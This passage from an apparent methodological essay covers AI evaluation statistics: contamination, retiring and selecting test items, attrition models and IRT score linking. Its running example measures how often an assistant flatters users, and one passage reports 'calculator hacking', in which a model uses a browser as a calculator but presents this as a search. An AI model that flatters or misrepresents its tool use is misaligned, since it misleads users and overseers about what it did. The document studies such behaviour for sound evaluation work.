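Zhang and colleagues made their fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of these papers and of the papers behind RealMath, an earlier benchmark of AI-written mathematics questions. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about dated events on Wikipedia and had o4-mini reword them without changing the options or answers.

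| Questions | Models | Change after the cutoff (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, physics | 8 | +0.4 to +5.9 |
| AI-written, mathematics | 8 | −5.2 to +4.1 |
| Fill in the blank, 400 of the same papers | 3 | −2.3 to −0.7 |
| Fill in the blank, RealMath papers | 3 | −5.3 to −3.5 |
| Wikipedia events, original wording | 3 | −7.6 to −1.0 |
| Wikipedia events, reworded | 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

The falls on the 400 papers are too small to mean much by themselves, because with five blanks per paper the standard error of each difference is at least about 2.2 points. The larger falls on the RealMath papers are better evidence. Rewording the Wikipedia questions also had a mixed effect, because GPT-4o-mini still lost 5.0 of its original 7.6 points.

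The team also reworded 400 LiveCodeBench problems, changing the names, setting and test values but keeping the method of solution. On the reworded versions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer scored clearly lower on problems from after their cutoffs. This is some evidence that familiar wording had helped on the older problems, because the drop should have remained if the later problems had simply needed harder methods. It is not conclusive, since rewording may also have made some problems easier to understand.

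Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment on OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They took 40 papers known to be in those data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the AI-written ones. Changing a question's format can therefore greatly weaken the link between the question and the text the model learned from.

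When scores don't fall after the cutoff, there are at least three possible reasons. The model may not have been trained on the older material. It may have been trained on it without getting better at questions in this form, though contamination could still affect other questions. Or the training may have helped, but the newer questions happened to be easier. A fall is just as hard to interpret, because the later questions may be harder.

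### Does rewriting an item make it fresh?

New items are expensive to write. GPQA, a science test with 448 questions, cost more than $120,000, or about $270 per question. Rewriting old items is much cheaper, and the LiveCodeBench result suggests it can remove the advantage models get from remembering them. Experiments that deliberately introduce contamination are less encouraging.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained four models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K problems, then tested them on that wording and on paraphrases that were not in the training data. Compared with problems that had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on the paraphrases. As in Singh's experiment, comparing scores on the two wordings would miss most of the effect, here an estimated 76% (interval 50% to 113%). The paraphrases kept the numbers and the answer,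 so training on the original problem could still help a model solve them.

This matters for their audit of real models, in which five small open models scored about the same on original and paraphrased questions from GSM8K and ARC. The similar scores limit how much the models could have benefited from the exact wording, but are much weaker evidence about whether the models had learned the questions.

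The audit also shows that rewording can create a gap without any leak. Opoku and Banahene wrote 100 further questions that had never been public and paraphrased them in the same way. Under one scoring method, two of the five models did 8.8 points better on the original wording of the science questions than on the paraphrases. Contamination could not have caused this gap, which is about as large as the biggest drop on GSM1k. There were only 40 science questions, and the researchers recommend that such a control set be at least as large as the main sample.

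The broadest study of rewriting is by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Clothes in Benchmarking?*. They tested 20 strategies, from adding typing errors to writing new questions on the same topic, using ten models and five benchmarks. They first checked that the models showed no sign of contamination, then trained each one on the test. They scored each strategy on two measures:

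- *Fidelity* is the share of items on which the clean model's result, right or wrong, stays the same after rewriting.
- *Resistance* is the share of rewritten items on which the result stays the same after the model has trained on the original test.

None of the 16 strategies that keep the meaning of a question had significantly higher resistance on every benchmark than leaving the test unchanged. Replacing words with synonyms in MMLU gave a fidelity of 0.94 but raised resistance under heavy contamination only from 0.85 to 0.86. The most elaborate combination raised resistance to 0.89 but lowered fidelity to 0.69. Some strategies worked well on one test but not on another. For example, translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.60 to 0.96 on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented documents, but made almost no difference on ARC.

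The other four strategies involve writing new questions based on the old ones, and Sun and colleagues tested them on ARC and MMLU. Resistance was significantly higher on both benchmarks, reaching about 0.97, but fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.77. They conclude that no existing strategy does well on both resistance and fidelity.

A refreshment sample does not need high fidelity, however. It only has to represent the same population, so some new scenarios can be harder than the ones they replace if others are easier. Low fidelity is still a warning, because these differences may not cancel out. In one example, a rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" added that the voter lived in the United States, which made the stored answer, that it depends on the country, wrong.

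### How far these comparisons can be trusted

None of these studies compared sets of items that had been split at random before the test became public. Recht and colleagues would have preferred such a split, but knew of none for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The studies therefore have to control for difficulty, and the available controls are poor. The models old enough to be uncontaminated were too weak or too few to show that GSM1k and the TruthfulQA copy closely matched their originals in difficulty. Opoku and Banahene's unpublished questions measure more directly how much rewording lowers scores, but their method misses most of the contamination it is meant to detect.

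A harder copy of a benchmark should lower the scores of similarly capable models by similar amounts, so differences between models' drops are better evidence of inflated scores than the drop for any one model. On GSM1k, several model families lost points while others with similar GSM8K scores lost almost none. Some GSM8K scores were therefore probably inflated, although the size of the effect remains uncertain. The ImageNet result is poor evidence of overuse because all the models' scores fell by similar amounts.

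Dividing the items at random before first use avoids most of these problems. For a flattery test that is already public, evaluators would have to rely on reference models. Nearly all of these studies used tests with a correct answer, so they offer little guidance on how well reference models would work for flattery. In open-ended conversations, a new set of scenarios could also change how strictly the judges score.

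## What if the items that are added or removed are not typical?

Even if evaluators divide items at random before first use, the suite can become atypical, depending on which items they later retire and add.

### How retirement changes a score

Evaluators usually retire an item because every model passes it, because it has leaked, or because it is faulty, and all three reasons are related to how models score on it. For example, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that recent models passed its standard test of disallowed requests almost perfectly. It planned to stop publishing that test and report a harder one instead.

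Suppose the flattery test's evaluators retire 200 of their 800 scenarios because no recent assistant has flattered in any of them. April's assistant flattered in 160 scenarios, all of them among the 600 that remain, so its rate rises from 20% to 26.7% although its behaviour hasn't changed. On an ability test, retiring the questions that every recent assistant answered correctly would lower the score. The evaluators could recalculate March's rate on the remaining scenarios, but it would be 32% (leaving aside the monthly rotation), and the fall since March would grow from 4 points to 5.3. They would also miss any flattery by later assistants in the retired scenarios.

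Removing leaked scenarios eliminates contaminated scores but can make the suite less typical. People like to share striking failures, so the scenarios that leak may be the ones most likely to provoke flattery.

Faulty items, a known problem in SWE-bench Verified, are easier to notice when a model fails them. Suppose 80 of the 800 scenarios have a bad pass criterion, and the judge wrongly records flattery in half of those. Reviewers who check only the 160 replies recorded as flattering will remove 40 scenarios and report 120 out of 760, or 15.8%. If they checked every scenario, they would remove all 80 faulty ones and report 120 out of 720, or 16.7%.

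### Three ways for data to go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing:

- *Missing completely at random*: nothing about the answers matters. For example, a storage fault deletes some results.
- *Missing at random*: only values that the analysts have recorded matter. The name is misleading, because the loss can be highly selective. Retiring scenarios according to their past scores is an example.
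- *Not missing at random*: the unseen value itself matters. A household whose main earner loses a job may move away before the next interview, so the survey never records the drop in income and its estimate of average income growth is too high.

When data are missing at random, analysts can use the remaining items to estimate results for missing items with the same history. This doesn't work for the 200 retired scenarios, even though their retirement depended only on recorded scores, because the rule removed every scenario in which no assistant had used flattery. To make such estimates, the evaluators would have needed to keep a few of those scenarios, chosen at random.

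### Eight cells and seven constraints

Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (1998), in *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples*, worked out how much a refreshment sample can reveal about dropout that depends on the unseen answers. In an invented example, 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and 365 of them leave before the second wave. Each person belongs to one of eight cells:

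| Answers in waves 1 and 2 | Stayed (observed) | Left (hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 80 | 160 |
| Yes, no | 100 | 50 |
| No, yes | 55 | 55 |
| No, no | 400 | 100 |

The analysts have seven constraints on these eight numbers. Four are the stayers' counts, and the fifth is the total, which implies 365 leavers. The sixth comes from the first wave, in which 210 of the leavers said yes. The seventh comes from the refreshment sample, in which 35% say yes at the second wave. Ignoring chance, this means that 350 of the original 1,000 people would have said yes at the second wave. Since 135 of the stayers did, 215 of the leavers would have.

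These constraints are enough to reject the idea that the answers are missing at random. Among stayers, 44% of those who first said yes and 12% of those who first said no answered yes in the second wave. If the leavers had behaved like stayers with the same first answer, only 24.7% of the original sample would have answered yes in that wave, not 35%.

The refreshment sample also gives the net change, a fall from 39% to 35%, without assuming anything about dropout. But it doesn't show how many people changed their answer. Let $x$ be the number of leavers who would have said yes twice. The other hidden cells are $210-x$, $215-x$ and $x-60$, so any $x$ from 60 to 210 fits the data. The total number of stayers and leavers who changed from no to yes could be anywhere from 60 to 210.

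Hirano and colleagues close the gap with an eighth constraint. In the yes-or-no version of their model, with $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, the log-odds of staying are

$$\alpha_0+\alpha_1Y_1+\alpha_2Y_2$$

In the *additive nonignorable model*, each answer can affect the chance of staying in the panel, but there is no *interaction*, meaning that no combination of answers has an extra effect. The data are missing at random if $\alpha_2=0$, so analysts can estimate $\alpha_2$ instead of assuming it is zero.

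With two yes-or-no answers, the constraint means that the first answer is as strongly linked to the second among leavers as among stayers. We can measure the link by an odds ratio, which for stayers is $(80\times400)/(100\times55)$, or about 5.8. Setting the leavers' ratio to the same value gives

$$\frac{x(x-60)}{(210-x)(215-x)}=5.8$$

and so $x=160$. In total, 110 people changed from no to yes, which matches the table because we built the example to satisfy the constraint.

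The method also assumes that taking part has not changed the stayers' answers. If panel conditioning had made them less willing to say yes, the model would wrongly attribute that effect to dropout.

### How well the correction works

Deng and colleagues tested the model on 500 simulated data sets, each with 10,000 panel members and a refreshment sample of 5,000. Dropout depended on both answers. Among other quantities, they estimated an intercept, the log-odds that someone who said no in the first wave would say yes in the second (with a background variable set to zero). Its true value was 0.3, equivalent to a probability of 57%.

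| Model of dropout | Average estimate | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | 0.54 | 0% |
| Only the second answer matters | 0.44 | 30% |
| Additive nonignorable | 0.30 | 98% |

The missing-at-random estimate corresponds to a probability of 63%. The additive model also did well in simulations where only one of the two answers affected dropout, so allowing for both caused no noticeable bias.

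In all these simulations, however, dropout satisfied the model's main assumption. Deng and colleagues then added an interaction of 1 to the log-odds of staying and ran 100 more simulations. The additive model's average estimate of the intercept fell to 0.14, and its estimate of the first answer's effect on the second rose to 0.99, against a true value of 0.7, so people's answers looked more stable than they were. Including the correct interaction in the model removed the bias.

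We cannot learn the interaction from real data, so Deng and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values. In our example, values from −1 to 1 put the number of people who changed from no to yes between 94 and 130, compared with 60 to 210 without any assumption. To judge what is plausible, we can translate the interaction into odds. In Deng and colleagues' simulation, an interaction of 1 meant that the odds of staying were about ten times as high for people who said yes twice as for people who switched from yes to no. If that seems too extreme, they suggest trying something like 0.2.

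An interaction could arise if people tend to leave a panel because they have changed their minds. In *Bayesian Latent Pattern Mixture Models for Handling Attrition in Panel Studies*, Si, Reiter and Hillygus (2015) worried that models without interactions may be unrealistic when a survey has many questions. They studied an election panel that had lost 1,011 of its 2,735 members by October 2008 and had a refreshment sample of 464. Their model sorts people into statistical classes and applies the necessary restriction within each class, which allows more complicated patterns of dropout overall, but the data still cannot fully test that restriction.

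### Two simpler estimators

Fitting the additive model to many variables can require heavy computation. Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition*, use a method called *raking*, which needs little more than multiplication and division. They assume that the probability of staying is one factor for the first answer times another factor for the second. In our example, raking works as follows:

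1. Start with the stayers' counts.
2. Scale the counts for each first answer to match the first-wave totals, 390 yes and 610 no.
3. Scale the counts for each second answer to match the refreshment sample, 350 yes and 650 no.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals fit.

After step 2, an estimated 247 people say yes in the second wave, which is the missing-at-random answer. The later steps bring in the refreshment sample, and the counts settle with 120 people changing from no to yes. The true number is 110. The estimate is off because we generated the example with a rule about the odds of staying, while raking assumes a similar rule about the probability of staying.

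In one of Franguridi and colleagues' simulations, 40% of the panel dropped out. Analysing only the members who stayed gave an average error of −0.46 in the target quantity, compared with −0.007 for raking. The simulated dropout followed raking's assumption, so the simulation tests the calculation but not that assumption.

Franguridi and Kosenkova (2026), in *Closed-form estimation and inference for panels with attrition and refreshment samples*, replace the repeated scaling with a single formula. They put the answers in order and make an assumption about everyone at or below a given pair of values. In the multiplicative version of their assumption, the formula reduces to

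$$F(z_1,z_2)=F^s(z_1,z_2)\cdot\frac{F_1(z_1)}{F_1^s(z_1)}\cdot\frac{F_2(z_2)}{F_2^s(z_2)}$$

Here $F(z_1,z_2)$ is the share of the full sample at or below $z_1$ in the first wave and $z_2$ in the second, $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the shares for each wave separately, and $s$ marks the same shares among stayers. All the terms on the right come from the panel or the refreshment sample, so no parameters need tuning.

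This assumption neither implies the one made by Hirano and colleagues nor follows from it, and the choice can matter a great deal:

| Method | People who changed from no to yes |
|---|---|
| True number | 110 |
| Missing at random | 74 |
| Additive nonignorable | 110 |
| Raking | 120 |
| Closed form, counting "no" as lower | 167 |
| Closed form, counting "yes" as lower | 65 |

The closed-form result depends on which answer we count as lower. This matters less for income, which has a natural order and which Franguridi and Kosenkova use in their application, but flattery scores are often yes or no.

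All these methods also require the refreshment sample to come from the same population as the panel, which may be hard to achieve. Franguridi and colleagues apply raking to the Understanding America Study, an internet panel that lost 904 of its 4,207 members between two waves. Of those who stayed, 75.6% were white, compared with about 61% of the refreshment sample. By a rough calculation, dropout alone could explain this gap only if about 9% of those who left were white. The refreshment sample therefore probably differed from the original panel even before anyone dropped out.

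### Which losses evaluators can avoid

Evaluators rarely need a model of dropout for test items, because they can rerun the retired items, or just a random sample of them. In the flattery test, they could run a random 50 of the 200 retired scenarios, with each one standing for four. If the assistant flatters in one of the 50, that counts as 4 of the 200, and the estimated rate for the original suite is 164 out of 800, or 20.5%. This takes 50 extra conversations and requires no assumption about why the scenarios were retired.

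Leaked and faulty scenarios need different treatment. A leaked scenario gives a contaminated score when it is rerun. If the evaluators retire its entire rotation group, the remaining groups are still random samples of the original stock. A faulty scenario was never a valid part of the population, so the evaluators should remove it from every wave. They should also check for faults before a scenario is first used, when there are no scores to influence which scenarios they inspect.

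Some losses are permanent, because human judges quit and companies withdraw models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of questions that are easy for people, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select its questions. Google withdrew the model before the researchers could test it, and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Evaluators who rerun a reference model through a company's service might not notice if the company replaced it in the same way.

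Individual replies can go missing as well. *Humanity's First Exam* groups its questions into families of four similar versions, and mainly measures the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly on four attempts each. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of requests and occasionally ran out of space before answering. It scored 63.0% when Kelly and colleagues counted these replies as failures, and 67.4% when they counted them as successes. When so few replies are missing, reporting both extremes is simpler than modelling the reasons.

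### Choosing new items because models fail them

A test that every model passes gives little information. Evaluators therefore often try out new items and keep the ones that models fail, so the items they add are not a random refreshment sample.

Suppose an assistant flatters 60% of the time in a fifth of all scenarios and 10% of the time in the rest, for an average of 20%. The evaluators try each new scenario once and keep it if the assistant flatters. Out of every 100 candidates, they keep on average 12 from the first group and 8 from the second. When they run these 20 scenarios again, the expected flattery rate is 40%, down from 100% in the trial but still twice the average across all scenarios.

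If 100 scenarios chosen this way join 700 typical ones, the suite's rate rises by 2.5 points. The exposed-minus-fresh gap is −20 points, which looks like severe contamination even if nothing has leaked. If every later group is chosen the same way, the suite's rate reaches 40% after eight months even though the assistant's behaviour never changes.

Kelly and colleagues selected questions in a milder way. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models made at least one mistake in four attempts. If each model has the same error rate $e$, a question gets in with probability

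$$1-(1-e)^{20}$$

which is 18% for an error rate of 1% and 88% for an error rate of 10%. They then wrote variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models failed. To get down to four versions per family, they removed a variant that reviewers had flagged or, if there was none, the one that models passed most often.

The five best models answered 96–98% of the final 544 questions correctly on a single attempt. They probably make fewer mistakes on equally simple everyday questions, and Kelly and colleagues say the test is not a uniform sample of everyday queries. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so their mistakes could not have influenced how the questions were written. However, the tested models' answers did inform the later quality review and the choice of which variant to drop. New models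 may also share weaknesses with the older ones the researchers used at the start.

The human results were selected in the opposite direction. A family stayed only if at least three of four people solved its original question, so human accuracy on the final questions had to be at least 75%. It was 90.8%, compared with 80.3% on all 315 candidates. Better questions may explain part of the increase, but keeping the questions on which people happened to do well would raise accuracy even if quality stayed the same.

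Kelly and colleagues published 28 of the 136 families and kept the rest private. They chose the public ones partly for how well they separated strong models from weak ones. The public and full sets rank models almost identically, but that doesn't mean models should get the same score on both. If a gap between public and private scores appears later, contamination will be only one possible explanation.

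They also recommend refreshing such tests continually. If each new edition again kept only questions that the latest models failed, scores could stay flat for years while models improved.

OpenAI has some evidence on how selecting for failure affects behaviour evaluations. It replaced its standard test with a harder one that uses conversations in which earlier models had not responded ideally, and it warns in the GPT-5.4 system card that the error rates on this test do not represent average use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared this kind of test with a uniform sample of real conversations, in which the new model rewrote the last reply. For 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in actual use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the selected prompts predicted the direction of change in 7 cases, which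 is about chance, and the uniform sample did so in 12.

There were only thirteen cases, and the two methods differed in more than how they selected prompts. Some predictions based on the uniform sample were also far off. One was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Across GPT-5.4's 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method was no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Still, the results suggest that a test built from earlier failures can be a poor guide even to whether a behaviour is becoming more common.

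Evaluators still need difficult items to find rare failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the uniform sample cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Evaluators can report a separate score for items chosen to provoke such behaviours, as long as they don't present it as the rate at which those behaviours occur.

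They can also include extra difficult items in the main suite if they know each item's chance of selection. Suppose the flattery team tries 1,000 new scenarios, and the assistant flatters in 200. The team adds a random 50 of those and a random 50 of the other 800. On a second run, the expected flattery rates are 40% and 15%. The plain average, 27.5%, is too high, but weighting the two halves by their shares of the original 1,000 gives

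$$0.2\times40\%+0.8\times15\%=20\%$$

which is the correct rate. The team must keep a record of the scenarios it rejected, since the weights depend on how many there were.

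## How can scores stay comparable while the questions change?

Weighting cannot correct a score when the new questions come from a different population, for instance because the evaluators wrote them a year later or made them harder on purpose. School testing agencies, which replace questions all the time, use a method called *linking*. They estimate how much harder the new questions are and put old and new scores on one scale.

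Most links rely on *anchor items*, which stay in use while the other questions change. Suppose two versions of an exam share 20 questions. If this year's students do better on those 20 than last year's did, they are probably more able. If they still do no better on the rest of the exam, the new questions are probably harder than the ones they replaced.

### Separating ability from difficulty

The simplest model for this is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each item $x$ a difficulty $\beta_x$:

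$$\Pr(\text{pass})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-\beta_x)}}$$

The log-odds of passing are then the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty, $\theta_m-\beta_x$, so a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. The Rasch model adds little on a single fixed test, where language models' Rasch abilities are effectively identical to the usual leaderboard metrics, according to Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025). It is more useful when two test-takers have answered different questions.

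In the flattery test, a pass is a reply without flattery, and $\theta$ is the assistant's resistance to flattering. Suppose March's assistant flatters in 20% of the old scenarios. We can set the difficulty of those scenarios to zero, because the scale needs a starting point. The team then writes a harder batch and keeps old scenarios as anchors. April's assistant flatters in 22.5% of the new scenarios and 15% of the anchors.

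1. March's assistant has an ability of $\ln(0.80/0.20)=1.39$.
2. The anchors put April's assistant at $\ln(0.85/0.15)=1.73$.
3. On the new batch its log-odds of passing are only $\ln(0.775/0.225)=1.24$, so the new scenarios are harder by 0.5.

The raw rates, 20% and 22.5%, suggest that the assistant got worse, but it actually improved by about 0.35. If May's assistant runs only on the new batch and flatters in 20% of it, we add 0.5 to its log-odds and estimate that it would flatter in 13% of the old scenarios. (The example treats all scenarios in a batch as equally difficult. Real programmes estimate each item's difficulty.)

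The tutorial *IRT Equating using mirt* describes three ways to do the fitting. Separate calibration fits each version of the test on its own, then shifts one scale until the anchors match. Anchored calibration fixes the anchors at their earlier difficulties and fits only what is new. *Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, uses this method to add benchmarks to an existing set. Concurrent calibration fits all the data together, which uses the most information but can change already published scores.

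### What happens when anchors leak

All three methods assume that the anchors are as difficult as before. In an AI evaluation the anchors have been in use longest, so they are also the items most likely to have influenced the model. Suppose exposure adds $\delta$ to the log-odds of passing every anchor. Then the estimated ability of the tested model and the estimated difficulty of the new batch are

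$$\hat\theta=\theta+\delta,\qquad \hat\beta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta-(\theta-\beta_{\text{new}})=\beta_{\text{new}}+\delta$$

The new scenarios' difficulty is overestimated by $\delta$, even though no model has seen them. In the example, if $\delta$ is 0.3, April's assistant flatters in 11.6% of the anchors instead of 15%, and the team estimates the new batch's difficulty at 0.8 instead of 0.5.

The error grows if each batch serves as the anchor for the next. The second batch starts with a difficulty that is too high by $\delta$, and by the time the team links a third batch to it, the second has also been exposed. After $k$ links the scale is off by $k\delta$. For an assistant that always flatters in 20% of scenarios of the original difficulty, the published series would look like this:

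| Links | Error in log-odds | Reported flattery rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 15.6% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 12.1% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 9.2% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 7.0% |

Chance errors in the links grow more slowly. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.2. A composite estimator also carries old errors forward, but unlike a chain of links, it shrinks them every month. Linking every batch directly to the original scenarios would stop the errors from adding up, but would expose those scenarios more each time.

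Leaked anchors also distort the scores of models that never saw them. Jurich, DeMars and Goodman (2012) simulated human exams in *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating* and found that cheating raised the linked scores of the entire group that took the compromised version. Similarly, the flattery team's new batch is rated 0.3 harder than it is, which inflates the score of a rival assistant tested on it. The team could still rank two assistants tested on that batch, but both would score too high relative to last year's.

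*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* applies this distinction between rankings and levels to contamination, which it treats as a failure of anchor items. It ranked 47 open models, from the Llama 3 generation and earlier, by their scores on four benchmarks and then on paraphrased questions. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect heavy contamination, since one model deliberately trained on the GSM8K test set fell 17 places. The correlation was 0.972 when newly generated questions replaced the paraphrases.

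These results are reassuring about leaderboards but not about trends. The analysis compares each public model with the median of the 47, so it cannot detect a rise in scores that all of them share. Such a rise would not change the ranking, but it would appear in full in a trend.

### Checking anchors for drift

The textbook chapter *Equating Tests. Part 2* recommends using many anchors, checking whether each one still works the same way, and removing those that don't. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo's English test does this across four separately calibrated quarters, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. Before linking a quarter, the researchers make a provisional link, remove the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, and repeat this up to five times.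 The final link also gives less weight to remaining anchors that disagree with the rest.

Removing anchor questions that stand out works when a minority of them has changed. Suppose two of ten anchors leak and become easier by 1.5 each, which makes the average anchor easier by 0.3. The two stand out, and removing them eliminates the error. If all ten become easier by 0.3, the average error is the same but no anchor stands out. A developer who trains on a whole suite could easily cause this uniform shift.

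Duolingo's method gives more weight to anchors with more responses because their difficulties are estimated more precisely. This would be risky in an AI evaluation, where the most-used anchors are usually the most exposed. Jewsbury and colleagues checked the method by comparing its estimates of item difficulty with those from a single analysis of all the data, and the two sets correlated at 0.998. This check can't show whether the scale has drifted, because both analyses could be wrong in the same way if every anchor had leaked.

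An evaluator may not notice even a large shift without many anchors. With 100 anchors, one reply to each and a pass rate of 85%, the standard error of the assistant's log-odds is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100\times0.85\times0.15}}=0.28$$

which is almost as large as the contamination in the example.

### Secrecy and limits on use

National and international assessments rely heavily on keeping questions secret. After a round, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) publishes some of its questions, replaces them with new ones, and keeps others secret for reuse. Each pupil answers only a small part of the test. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, also keeps the questions it uses for trends secret and releases others as examples. It publishes a *link error*, an extra margin of uncertainty for comparisons between years, because a different choice of shared questions would have given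 a slightly different trend.

Keeping test items secret works better in schools than it would for AI, because most pupils never take a later NAEP test, while a developer can log the items and train its next model on them.

In computerised exams that use *adaptive testing*, the computer chooses each question to suit the test-taker's estimated ability, so a few very informative questions come up again and again. Testing agencies respond with *exposure control*, which limits how often the computer can use a question. For example, the computer may have to randomly skip a frequently chosen question and use the next best one.

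Limits of this kind would need to be much stricter for AI. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 items and gives each model a random 50, so each item has a 5% chance of being used in each test. After 20 tests of one company's models, the company has received $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, of the items. Twenty people taking an exam this way would together see the same share, but each would see only 5%. Evaluators should therefore track the share of items each developer has received, and retire anchors by that measure.

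### Linking through models

Evaluators can use frozen models, rather than old items, as the link. Suppose a reference model that was never exposed to the flattery scenarios passes 70% of the old ones and 58.6% of the new ones. Its log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.35, so the new batch is harder by 0.5, regardless of how April's assistant has changed. This assumes that changing the scenarios shifts both models' log-odds equally, the same parallel-trends assumption that the reference-model estimator needs.

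*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) has every language model respond to every item, so the same group of models calibrates all the subsets. The paper notes that this is rarely feasible with people. Students taking school tests, for example, learn and tire as they answer more items.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, built an evaluation around a fixed panel of nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, covers refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions and resisting sycophancy. It works as follows:

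1. Each panel model responds 40 times to every candidate item. An item becomes an anchor if at least one panel model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. For sycophancy there are 416 anchors.
2. The researchers fit the Rasch model and lock the anchors' difficulties. They then estimate a new model's ability from its results on the anchors.
3. If the new model falls outside the panel's range, a search program composes items that this model passes about half the time. The panel responds to them too, which places them on the existing scale.

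Dropping one model from the panel and refitting changed the estimated difficulty of a typical sycophancy anchor by only 0.09 in log-odds, though one shift in 20 was about 0.5 or more. The dropped model's estimated ability changed by at most 0.08. The statistical model fits individual items less well. On the sycophancy items composed for panel models, predicted and actual pass rates typically differed by 20 to 25 points, whereas chance variation in 40 replies would explain a difference of about 8 points. Items that are hard for one model are evidently not always hard for another, so an evaluator needs many items per link.

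The scale is also less reliable beyond the panel's range. Wang and colleagues tested five more models in the four categories, and 7 of the 20 results fell outside that range. On refusing harmful requests, the most cautious panel model had an ability of 1.05, while Falcon-H1R-7B scored 4.91 on a small adaptive selection of anchors, 3.60 on all the anchors, and 3.28 once 47 new items were included. The published standard error for the last estimate is 0.03, but it leaves out any uncertainty in the item difficulties.

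Calibrating through the panel keeps contamination in the tested model from affecting the difficulty of new items. The estimate in step 2 is still vulnerable, because a model trained on the anchors would score too high by $\delta$. An evaluator could check for this contamination by composing new items for every model, including those within the panel's range, and comparing each model's ability on the new items and on the anchors. Chance results partly determine which items the search program picks, so the model should answer those items again before the comparison.

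Choosing reference models first and writing the items afterwards is easier than finding clean reference models for an old benchmark. *Contamination Inflates Scores* examined one set of 12 models and found none old enough to count as clean for 9 of 11 benchmarks. When the panel becomes too weak, the evaluator can add a stronger frozen model and have it respond to the same unexposed items as the old panel.

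### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a similar method to link whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a slope to the Rasch model:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI but about 35 on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks.

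The benchmarks share no items, so the fit links them through models that have taken several of them. A model needs at least four scores to be included. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

Epoch AI estimates all models' values in a single fit, so a model's value can change even when its own scores haven't. The values in a trend plot should therefore all come from the same fit.

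Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are therefore the anchors, and errors in their scores affect every other model's score. For example, if contamination made the gap between them look 10% larger than it is, a model that should be at 170 would appear at 130 + 40/1.1, or about 166.

Contaminated benchmarks can distort the index in the same way as contaminated anchor items. If recent models have inflated scores on older public tests, the models will look too capable, and a new test on which they do worse will look too hard. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively.

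A single scale can also hide real differences between models. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* objects to using a single scale because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, and it fits four abilities instead of one. This is a reason for a behaviour evaluation to link flattery scores only to other flattery scores, as Dynamic Boundary Evaluation does by keeping a separate scale for each category.

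### When a correction breaks the series

Questions sometimes change because the old ones were wrong. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. Reviewers for Epoch AI once rechecked a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

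Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank similarly on the new version but all score higher. A chart that joined old scores to new ones would therefore show a jump in June even if the models had not improved.

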